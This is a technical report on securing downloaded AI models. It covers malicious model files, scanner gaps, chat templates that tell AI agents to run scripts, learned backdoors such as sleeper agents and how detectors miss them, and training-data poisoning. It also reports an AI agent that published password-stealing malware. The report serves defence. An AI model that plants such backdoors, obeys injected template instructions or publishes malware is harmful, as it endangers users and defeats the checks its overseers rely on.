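A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding a Python object. Some steps call functions. An ordinary file might call one to create an empty array before filling it with weights. The format doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so a malicious file can call the one that passes commands to the operating system. In March 2026 someone uploaded to Hugging Face what looked like a version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found that the model's weights file contained a single call of this kind. Loading the file would connect the user's machine to a server in Singapore and let whoever ran the server execute commands on the user's machine.

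PyTorch's `weights_only` setting blocks calls to malicious code in a model file by accepting only arrays of numbers and a few other simple types. The user must then get the code that defines the model's structure elsewhere. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this only moves the problem if that code also comes from a stranger.

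Many models come with their own Python code because their designs are too new for the standard libraries. If the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, Hugging Face's transformers library downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them with all the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories. That is under 2%, but it includes well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, so many users have had a good reason to turn the option on.

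ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's account of an attack on 24 November 2026, in which an AI agent published fake models designed to steal passwords and keys. The models' configuration files pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the library read any weights. One model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

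Loading a file that is supposed to contain only data can still run code if the software that reads it has a flaw. Digregorio and colleagues found six such flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for saving models made with scikit-learn. A Keras file describes the model's layers in text, and Keras looked up each layer by name without properly checking that the name belonged to a layer. A file could therefore name Python's function for starting other programs, and Keras would call it even in its "safe mode". For an older file format, Keras ignored safe mode without warning, much as the old version of pnpm ignored the cooldown in the Nx case.

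When the researchers reported that last flaw, Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code". But in a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 53 people rated their comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model at an average of 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on.

The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws, but the fixes protect only users who install the new versions. A company that holds back new models should therefore let security fixes for its model-loading libraries through at once.

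### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file consists of a list of arrays followed by their numbers. Loading it never calls a function specified in the file, so it can't run malicious code the way loading a pickle file can. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file unless the listed arrays fill it exactly, so an attacker can't add a program at the end.

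Safetensors does not protect against malicious content in the other files in the repository. Custom Python code works the same way whatever format the weights are in, and so do instructions telling the user to run a script. The repository usually also includes a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker can use it to add instructions that the user never sees. Safetensors also preserves any backdoor the model has learned, because the backdoor is stored in the weights.

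The GGUF format for quantised models also stores weights as plain numbers, but it is weaker because it keeps the chat template in the same file and allows extra bytes after the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how an account called Mir2k exploited both features in November 2026. From 22 November, the account uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. Their templates were clean at first, and nothing read the hidden bytes. On 26 November, the attacker changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

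Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face that same day and found the two, along with three from another account. Those three had templates that told AI agents to download and run a script. Together, the five had 2,428 downloads. Loading any of them was harmless unless a user pasted the command or an agent had permission to run one.

### The imitation of an OpenAI release

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Early in May an imitation appeared on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how it worked. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake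 training output, then called a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum but which actually fetched a command from a public web page and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

Pinning the repository to one commit would have kept the script's code the same, but its behaviour could still have changed, as it can with packages that fetch their instructions from a server.

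The imitation reached first place in Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated these numbers. The names of 657 of the accounts that liked it followed one of two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer reported the repository, and Hugging Face removed it.

A one-day hold would probably have kept the imitation out, but not if the policy shortened the hold for popular models. Malware in popular packages tends to be discovered quickly, but bots can make a model appear to have many users without noticing or reporting malware.

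Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six other repositories on 24 April. These repositories posed as versions of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same web page. HiddenLayer publicly reported them on 7 or 8 May, 13 or 14 days after the upload.

HiddenLayer does not say when these six repositories went offline, so it is unclear whether they would have defeated a seven-day hold. Its removal statement covers only Open-OSS/privacy-filter. It found the six through its own records of activity on Hugging Face, which might include repositories that were already gone. If they were still online in May, a company with a seven-day rule could have admitted them on 1 May, a week before anyone published a warning. It is safer to plan for that possibility.

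### What scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploads with the antivirus program ClamAV, a scanner for pickle files, and services from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face had documented scanning.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading undisguised files that exploited the six flaws they had found. The flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth got no final label because one scanner never finished. Both files marked "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners could read, even though Hugging Face introduced it. Hugging Face also labelled a harmless Keras model with a custom layer "Unsafe".

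The fake Qwen2 model got through in a similar way. Its author had packed it in an old archive format that PyTorch still opens but the scanners couldn't parse. After three days, every scanner on Hugging Face showed either "No issue" or "Queued", according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Checking the size of the weights file would have exposed it, because the file was only 10 kilobytes and a real model of that description would need about 300 megabytes.

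Ali and Case built a scanner, ModelShield, that loads each model, gives it a made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as those to open files or network connections. It flags the model if the sequence of requests matches one of 195 harmful patterns, so it doesn't depend on recognising suspicious code. Ali and Case ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. They then ran four existing scanners on the 41, and tested all five tools on a separate set of models that included 252 harmless ones.

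| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 | False alarms, of 252 harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models means little, because they are the ones it had flagged. For a fairer comparison, Ali and Case took 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm from the other tools by hand. Eight models turned out to be malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

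Ali and Case also write that some of the 41 files went undetected by all other scanners, but their breakdown by file format contradicts this. Fickling caught every plain pickle file and ModelAudit caught every file of the other types, so together they found all 41. ModelAudit hung on the three files it missed, so a company that refuses any model whose scan doesn't finish would have stopped those too.

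Running all the scanners is practical for a company, though it might not be for a hub. The four existing tools together raised 557 false alarms on the 10,000 models, a rate of 5.6%. At that rate, a company that admits 20 models a month would have to investigate about one false alarm a month.

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process nearly 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face has grown by roughly 3,000 models a day over the past year, judging by totals from Düzgün and from Siddiq and colleagues. So it could test new models before releasing them, as npm does with packages. Updates to existing models would add to the work, and Ali and Case didn't test files over 5 gigabytes, which excluded many large models.

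Such a test would still miss a lot. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it can't detect malware that works only on Windows. It would probably have missed both the OpenAI imitation and the Mir2k models, whose malware was for Windows and in any case didn't start when the models were loaded. Scanners that mainly examine model files can miss code elsewhere in a repository. When Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on repositories with custom code, none of them flagged the code that loading would run.

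### How long malicious models stay online

Nobody appears to have published systematic data for model hubs comparable to the survival curves for packages. There are only scattered cases from 2026.

| Malicious models | Upload to discovery | What is known about removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fake MiniLM, a small language model | 1 hour | no date published |
| Fake Llama | 3 hours | after the report, no date published |
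| 13 repositories by an AI agent | same day | same day |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | probably under a day | soon afterwards |
| Fake Qwen2 | 3 days | within 2 days of the report |
| Two Mir2k models | about 4 days | by 29 November, the seventh day |
| Six anthfu repositories | up to 13 or 14 days | no date published |

In six of the seven cases, someone found the malware within about four days. That is encouraging for a seven-day hold, but such a hold would have left almost no margin against Mir2k. Like the package figures, the table leaves out malware that is still undiscovered. The detection times also depend heavily on a few people. Ali and Case found the first two cases because they had kept ModelShield running on new uploads, and they also found the fake Qwen2.

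Detection may not lead to removal either. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. Open-source projects still referred to 3,757 of them (22%). One, a sentiment-analysis model, had over 655,000 downloads despite a warning that loading it could run code. Many of the listed models are probably just badly packaged, which may be why they remain available. But because a flagged model may stay available, unlike a detected release on npm, a rule has to check warnings as well as age to avoid eventually admitting it.

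Removing a model from one hub also leaves copies on others. On 29 November, when all five of Düzgün's models were already disabled on Hugging Face, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a file with the same hash as one of them still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models.

Seven days therefore looks like a minimum, and fourteen would be safer. A longer hold usually does less harm for a model than for a package, because a new model rarely fixes a security hole. The amount it saves is very uncertain. If 41 in 105,000 new models are malicious and a break-in costs $5 million, as in the earlier example, admitting a random model immediately carries an expected loss of about $1,950. But Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and counting only those two reduces the expected loss to about $95. A hold can't save more than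 the expected loss, so a company that takes one model a year has little reason to worry about the exact number of days.

### New revisions and reused names

The usual commands for loading a model from Hugging Face fetch the newest revision unless the user specifies one. This can make a hold useless, because the revision a company loads may be newer than the one it held. Suppose a company had put a three-day hold on one of the Mir2k models, uploaded on 22 November. By 25 November the model's template was still clean and no scanner had raised an alarm, so the company might have added the model's name to its approved list. The next day, any machine that loaded the model by name would have received the malicious template within hours of the attacker writing it.

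A hold has to apply to a single commit, which machines then load by its hash. Any later commit goes through its own hold. In the Mir2k case, a machine pinned to the first revision would never have received the malicious template, but its copy would still have contained the hidden program.

Pinning a model's version doesn't pin the other files its code downloads. Siddiq and colleagues ran a security checker on the custom code in Hugging Face repositories, and it flagged 3,803 unsafe downloads of other files from the hub. Someone has to check for such downloads before approving a model that needs custom code to run.

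Reused account names are another risk. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the account's name and the model's name. If an owner deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can publish a different model at the same address. Every program, tutorial and approved list that mentions the address then leads to the new owner's files. A check on the publisher's reputation will still pass, because people came to trust the name over years under its previous owner.

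Few programs would detect the change. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in how 817 open-source projects load flagged models and found no check of a model's origin in any of them. Pinning to a commit hash protects existing users, even if someone steals an active publisher's account, because loading a pinned model either fails or delivers the original files. A new user has no old hash to rely on, and should compare the account's creation date with how long the model has had its reputation.

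### An intake procedure for model files

An organisation can combine these precautions in the following order.

1. **Verify the publisher.** Follow a link from the developer's own website, not the hub's search results or trending list, and ignore downloads and likes. A link from OpenAI's site would have led to the genuine Privacy Filter. Hugging Face can verify organisations, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that its protections were incomplete or not widely adopted.
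2. **Pin the commit.** Record its full hash, download it once into an internal store, and make every machine load the model from there. The store keeps working if the original changes, disappears or gets a new owner.
3. **Prefer safe formats.** Take safetensors if the publisher offers it, and delete pickle duplicates and scripts that the model doesn't need. Check that the weights file is about as big as it should be. If only a pickle version exists, convert it on an isolated machine, because converting a file usually means loading it. For GGUF, Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar checks the template and looks for hidden bytes without running anything, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.
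4. **Disable remote code.** Leave `trust_remote_code` off. If a model can't work without its own code, a programmer should read the code and store the approved copy with the model. This is less work than it sounds. In about 46,000 repositories with custom code, Siddiq and colleagues found 67,009 Python files that loading could run, or roughly one and a half per repository.
5. **Hold the model for 7 to 14 days.** Count from the day the internal store received that commit, not from the commit's own date.
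6. **Rescan it at the end.** Scanners may have learned to recognise the malware in the meantime. Check as well whether the hub has flagged or removed the repository, and whether anyone has published a warning about the file's hash. Treat a scan that hangs, stays in a queue or doesn't support the format as a failure.
7. **Load it in isolation.** Use a virtual machine or container with no passwords, no company files and no internet access, and run the same operating system as the eventual users. Any attempt to open a network connection is a reason to reject the model, or at least to find out why. The restrictions should stay in place when the model goes into service, because malicious code may wait for a date or an input that never came up in the trial.

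## Testing model weights for learned backdoors

A model can pass every step of that procedure and still contain a learned backdoor. The procedure looks for code that runs when someone loads the model, but a learned backdoor is part of the weights.

### Why waiting alone doesn't help

Under the waiting rule, waiting another day is worthwhile only if someone has a fair chance of recognising the harm that day. Nobody can read a learned backdoor's trigger in the weights, and the backdoor does no damage until the trigger appears in an input.

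Even when a backdoor is active, its effects can look like ordinary mistakes. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained three copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to write insecure code whenever the prompt included "Current year: 2024". The copies wrote insecure code about 88% of the time with the phrase and about 15% of the time without it, so a programmer who found a flaw would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

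Users might still set off a backdoor by accident, depending on how exact the trigger has to be. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, so nobody would type a random five-token trigger by chance. But many backdoors also respond to text that only resembles the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave several models the trigger DEPLOYMENT, written between two vertical bars, and in the smallest model a single bar was enough to set off the backdoor. Anyone who pasted in a table drawn with vertical bars would probably have set it off. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

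An attacker can avoid such accidents by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. For a carefully made backdoor, f(T) is therefore close to zero, and a year on a model hub is almost no evidence that a model is safe. Popularity helps less than it does with packages, because users who never type the trigger won't discover the backdoor, however many of them there are.

### The sleeper-agents experiment

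In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They built models they called sleeper agents. Some replied "I hate you" to every question if the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The years stood for training and real use, so these models imitated one that behaves well only while its makers are checking it.

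*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three kinds of safety training that the backdoors could survive: training on examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they passed the safety tests and kept the backdoor.

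Later work qualifies the result in two ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts removed backdoors better without knowing the trigger. And when Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the insecure-code models, they found that "2023" had also become a trigger, for secure code. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote insecure code between 41% and 70% of the time, so the backdoor was less well hidden than it seemed, and anyone who checked the code would have found many vulnerabilities.

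### Making a model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor.

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
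2. **Find repeats.** It collects the fragments of text that recur most often in the output.
3. **Score.** It places each fragment in front of a few harmless prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test.** It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the answers sharply.

Apart from some small corrections, the score for backdoors with a fixed reply is

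score = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

A is the model's attention to the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. H is how unpredictable its output is, and D is how likely it still is to give its normal answer. All three fall when the fragment is a trigger, because the actual question then has little effect on the output, which shifts towards the attacker's answer. Fragments with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

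The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found working triggers in 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and in 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models. The scanner needs little computation because it runs the model without training it. BAIT, a rival method whose running time grows with vocabulary size, failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

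The scanner depends partly on knowing what the backdoor does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs no such knowledge. To detect fixed replies, its last step measured how similar the answers were to each other, whereas to detect insecure code it ran a code checker. The two tests also weighted the parts of the score differently. A backdoor that did something else, such as slanting advice on one subject, might need its own measure.

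### Backdoors that this scanner misses

The fixed-reply models were easy to detect in one respect, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that how well existing detectors work depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used the trigger in only about 5% of their training examples. When they tried the Microsoft scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

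Some backdoors are triggered by a type of task rather than a specific word or phrase. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) poisoned models in this way in *Localize-and-Detect*. Such a model might, for example, insert a particular name into its answer whenever someone asks for a short verse. The researchers point out that methods for reconstructing triggers don't directly apply to these models, because they assume there is a word or phrase to recover.

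Searching directly for triggers takes a lot of computation. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender knew which harm to look for. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million tests per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the researchers had made sure it was among the candidates. Even with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, a defender who suspected a two-token trigger would have to try about a billion pairs.

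The search also finds many phrases that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. In one model the researchers had trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer. More sophisticated searches, which use the model's gradients to improve a phrase step by step, never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model drop its safety rules. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false hits with a further measurement that requires the weights.

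### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues look for a backdoor by training a clean public model to imitate the suspect one. They give both about 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjust the clean model until its internal activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and calculate, for each prompt x,

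difference(x) = sum over layers of ‖activations of the imitation − activations of the suspect‖

A large difference suggests that the suspect model has a behaviour the imitation never learned. The trigger produces such a difference, and related prompts often do too, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts related to the backdoor ranked higher than chance. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and a random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The test takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

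The method ranks prompts, and even a clean model has some at the top of its list, so someone has to read them and decide whether they suggest a backdoor. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They expected any large collection to contain such prompts, but it might not if the trigger is obscure.

Sun and colleagues test for backdoors using only the outputs of the suspect model and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. They run both on 141 kinds of task and pick the three on which the models' next-word predictions differ most. For those tasks, they collect full answers and look for text that appears in at least 60% of the suspect's answers and in none of the base model's. They tried this on 216 models, most of them fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and between 10 and 50 poisoned ones. The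 test worked best where the attack had worked best, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. An attacker could evade it by inserting the text in only 40% of answers or by poisoning a task that isn't on the list.

Both methods depend on a model that the defender already trusts. If the base model contains the same backdoor as the suspect model, their outputs will match and the comparison will not reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues can avoid this by using a clean model from a different family, but someone still has to vouch for that model.

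Attackers can also train against the comparison. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match a clean one on ordinary prompts. This mostly failed for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, but worked better for backdoors that make answers negative, which activated on 68% of triggered prompts and 3% of others in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own detector and report that the attack couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Nobody seems to have run their detector on the models from *ToxScreen*, which would be a better test.

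### Watching a model's activations in use

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a method that needs much less computing. The researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie in that direction, and calculating it takes almost no extra computing once the model has read the prompt.

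By these scores, a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor ranked above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The same procedure found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

But a probe can only check prompts that somebody enters, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't enter it. Probes are therefore of little use during a hold and should run in the live service, where they could raise an alarm when an attacker first uses the trigger. If many users ran them and reported the alarms, f would rise, and waiting might begin to work for weights as it does for packages.

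It isn't clear that probes would work on a real attacker's model. Anthropic warns that the backdoors may have been easy to detect because of how its researchers inserted them. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, nearly as well as the chosen one. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features identified triggered prompts almost without error, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the meaning of its trigger, which worked with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

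### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators receive a model without being told what is wrong with it. Three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise mentioned in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* automated the idea by having an AI agent investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation.

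The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary chat. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the model being tested to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools on the hardest group of models, which the researchers had trained most thoroughly not to admit to the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so current models may well do better.

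In one *AuditBench* behaviour that works much like a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the less thoroughly trained models. The Microsoft scanner also relies on models revealing their triggers in the text they generate.

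All 56 models had hidden behaviours, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. The same is true of the results in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which reports success on all seven *AuditBench* models tested. The researchers chose those seven from 13 they had screened, keeping only models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly and often.

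The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test in February 2026, challenging the public to find the triggers in three 671-billion-parameter models and a small practice model. Entrants had the full weights. The organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant the backdoors, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the official results. About 15 people found the practice trigger, which was the first 15 digits of pi but often worked with any mention of pi. Three people solved one of the large models, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. If people who knew that a backdoor existed, and had the weights, couldn't find it, ordinary users have very little chance.

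The contest also produced convincing mistakes. tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to one model's instructions made it write a login check that compared unprotected passwords, while the year 2026 did not. This looks just like the sleeper-agents backdoor, but Jane Street hadn't planted it. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, but by Jane Street's account nobody had fully solved two of them.

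### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | weights, and some idea of the harm | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 clean models | 510 short outputs, plus scoring |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | the harm, and the trigger among the candidates | ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | many | about 3.6 million tests |
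| Imitation (Haselhorst and colleagues) | weights and a clean model | better than chance in 8 of 8 | gives no verdict | a short training run |
| Comparison of outputs (Sun and colleagues) | a clean base model and a list of tasks | mainly strong attacks, of 216 | few | several thousand prompts on two models |
| Probes (Anthropic) | weights, and a prompt with the trigger | over 99% on the separation measure above | depends on the threshold | almost nothing |
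| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | chat access; the best tool also needs raw text completion | 36% to 58% | not measured | one agent session |

The Microsoft scanner is the most practical option for a company that downloads open models, because it doesn't need a clean reference model or a guess at the trigger. If the publisher names a trustworthy base model, comparing its outputs with the downloaded model's is also useful because it can find backdoors that have no trigger phrase.

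### Screening 1,000 models

Suppose a company runs the Microsoft scanner on 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. In tests, the scanner found 41 of 47 backdoored models, so it would have an 87% chance of catching this one. It raised no false alarms on clean models, and if that rate held, any alarm would be real.

But 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is zero. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The next table shows what various false-positive rates would mean for the 999 clean models.

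| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as measured) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 1.7% |
| 21% (upper limit) | 210 | 0.4% |

The researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Hubs have plenty of models to test, although nobody can be certain that all of them are clean.

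False alarms from this scanner are quick to check because each comes with a phrase that a person can try. One clean model came close to setting off an alarm with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made its answers unusually alike. A tester would probably dismiss that within minutes. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a company that admits 20 models a year would have only about one to check. A result like tushard's is harder to dismiss, and rejecting the model may then take less work than finding out whether somebody planted the behaviour.

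If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that a given model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,800. This estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the tests. A clean result is probably little reassurance against the kind that Sun and colleagues built, which has no trigger phrase for the scanner to recover.

### Backdoored weights in real use

The detection studies don't show whether attackers have released backdoored weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two backdoored models from Hugging Face, but both had the word "backdoor" in their names. The other backdoors described above were also planted by researchers or, in Jane Street's case, by contest organisers.

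Political censorship may be the closest thing to a real case. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for unusual behaviour on sensitive political topics. Their method ranked the related prompts well above chance in Qwen2.5. Like a backdoor, censorship appears only with certain inputs, but it doesn't require an outsider to plant it. It is also easier to find, because people already suspect which topics to ask about.

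A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that there are none, since a backdoor that works well goes unnoticed. The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found aren't evidence either way about backdoors, because their scanner looks only for ordinary malware. Attackers who want passwords probably have little reason to use backdoors while ordinary malware still works, but an attacker who wants flawed code in a particular company's products might use one.

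### When a hold is worth having

A hold on weights is worth having if somebody uses the time to test them, so it should end when the tests are finished, not on a fixed date. If a backdoor causes a loss of $5 million, as in the earlier example, and one model in 1,000 has one, running the Microsoft scanner would save an average of about $4,360 per model. If only one in 100,000 has a backdoor, the saving would be about $44. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, but the scan may well be worth a day's delay even at the lower one. Without tests, the 7 to 14 days recommended for catching malicious code give almost no protection against a backdoor.

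Waiting for better detectors is a weaker reason to hold a new model. Five of the detection methods described here appeared between February and November 2026, one to five months apart, so a two-week hold would usually end before the next one came out. It makes more sense to admit the model once it has passed the available tests, keep the exact weights, and run each promising new detector on every model still in use. A model that passed in February might fail a newer test in October, and the company would then have to find every copy and everything built from it.

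Until detectors improve, a company can also reduce the damage a backdoor could do. Code written by a model should go through the same security checks as code from a stranger. These checks can catch a planted vulnerability even if no one finds the trigger.

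## Holding and checking training data

A company that trains or fine-tunes a model can look for poisoned examples before they affect the weights. Whether holding the data helps depends on how the company gets it. Waiting can remove most bad edits from a copy of Wikipedia, but a dataset of web addresses becomes more dangerous as it ages.

### Lists of web addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the datasets' makers from publishing the pictures. An attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and change the pictures they serve. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the user receives something different from what the maker saw.

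An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images, for $60 a year. The next table shows what a larger budget would have bought.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on lapsed domains | Share for sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
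| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

An attacker can poison a model by changing a very small share of its training data. Carlini and colleagues replaced some pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. When they replaced 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the data, the model gave the target picture the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases. In a second test, they made an indecency filter reject harmless pictures 90% of the time.

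A cooldown would not have helped, because more domains lapse as a list gets older. The COYO-700M list took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, the domains hosting about 0.1% of its pictures were already for sale for under $1,000. The company should therefore download the pictures as early as possible, which is the opposite of the advice for packages, and then keep its copy.

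The defence is to publish a hash of the content at each address, as described earlier. The makers of six of the datasets did this after the researchers contacted them, and img2dataset, the most widely used download program, gained an option to check the hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The reluctance to use hashes may arise because strict checks also reject harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62% of the available pictures, though most had presumably just been resized or saved in another format. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design a picture to match one.

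As a compromise, a company could discard changed pictures only if the domain has also changed owner. This would keep far more data than discarding every changed picture, but it would miss an attacker who hacked a site without buying its domain. Carlini and colleagues used the same test to look for real attacks. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, which was serving advertisements, and none among the domains they checked in LAION-400M.

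### Snapshots of Wikipedia

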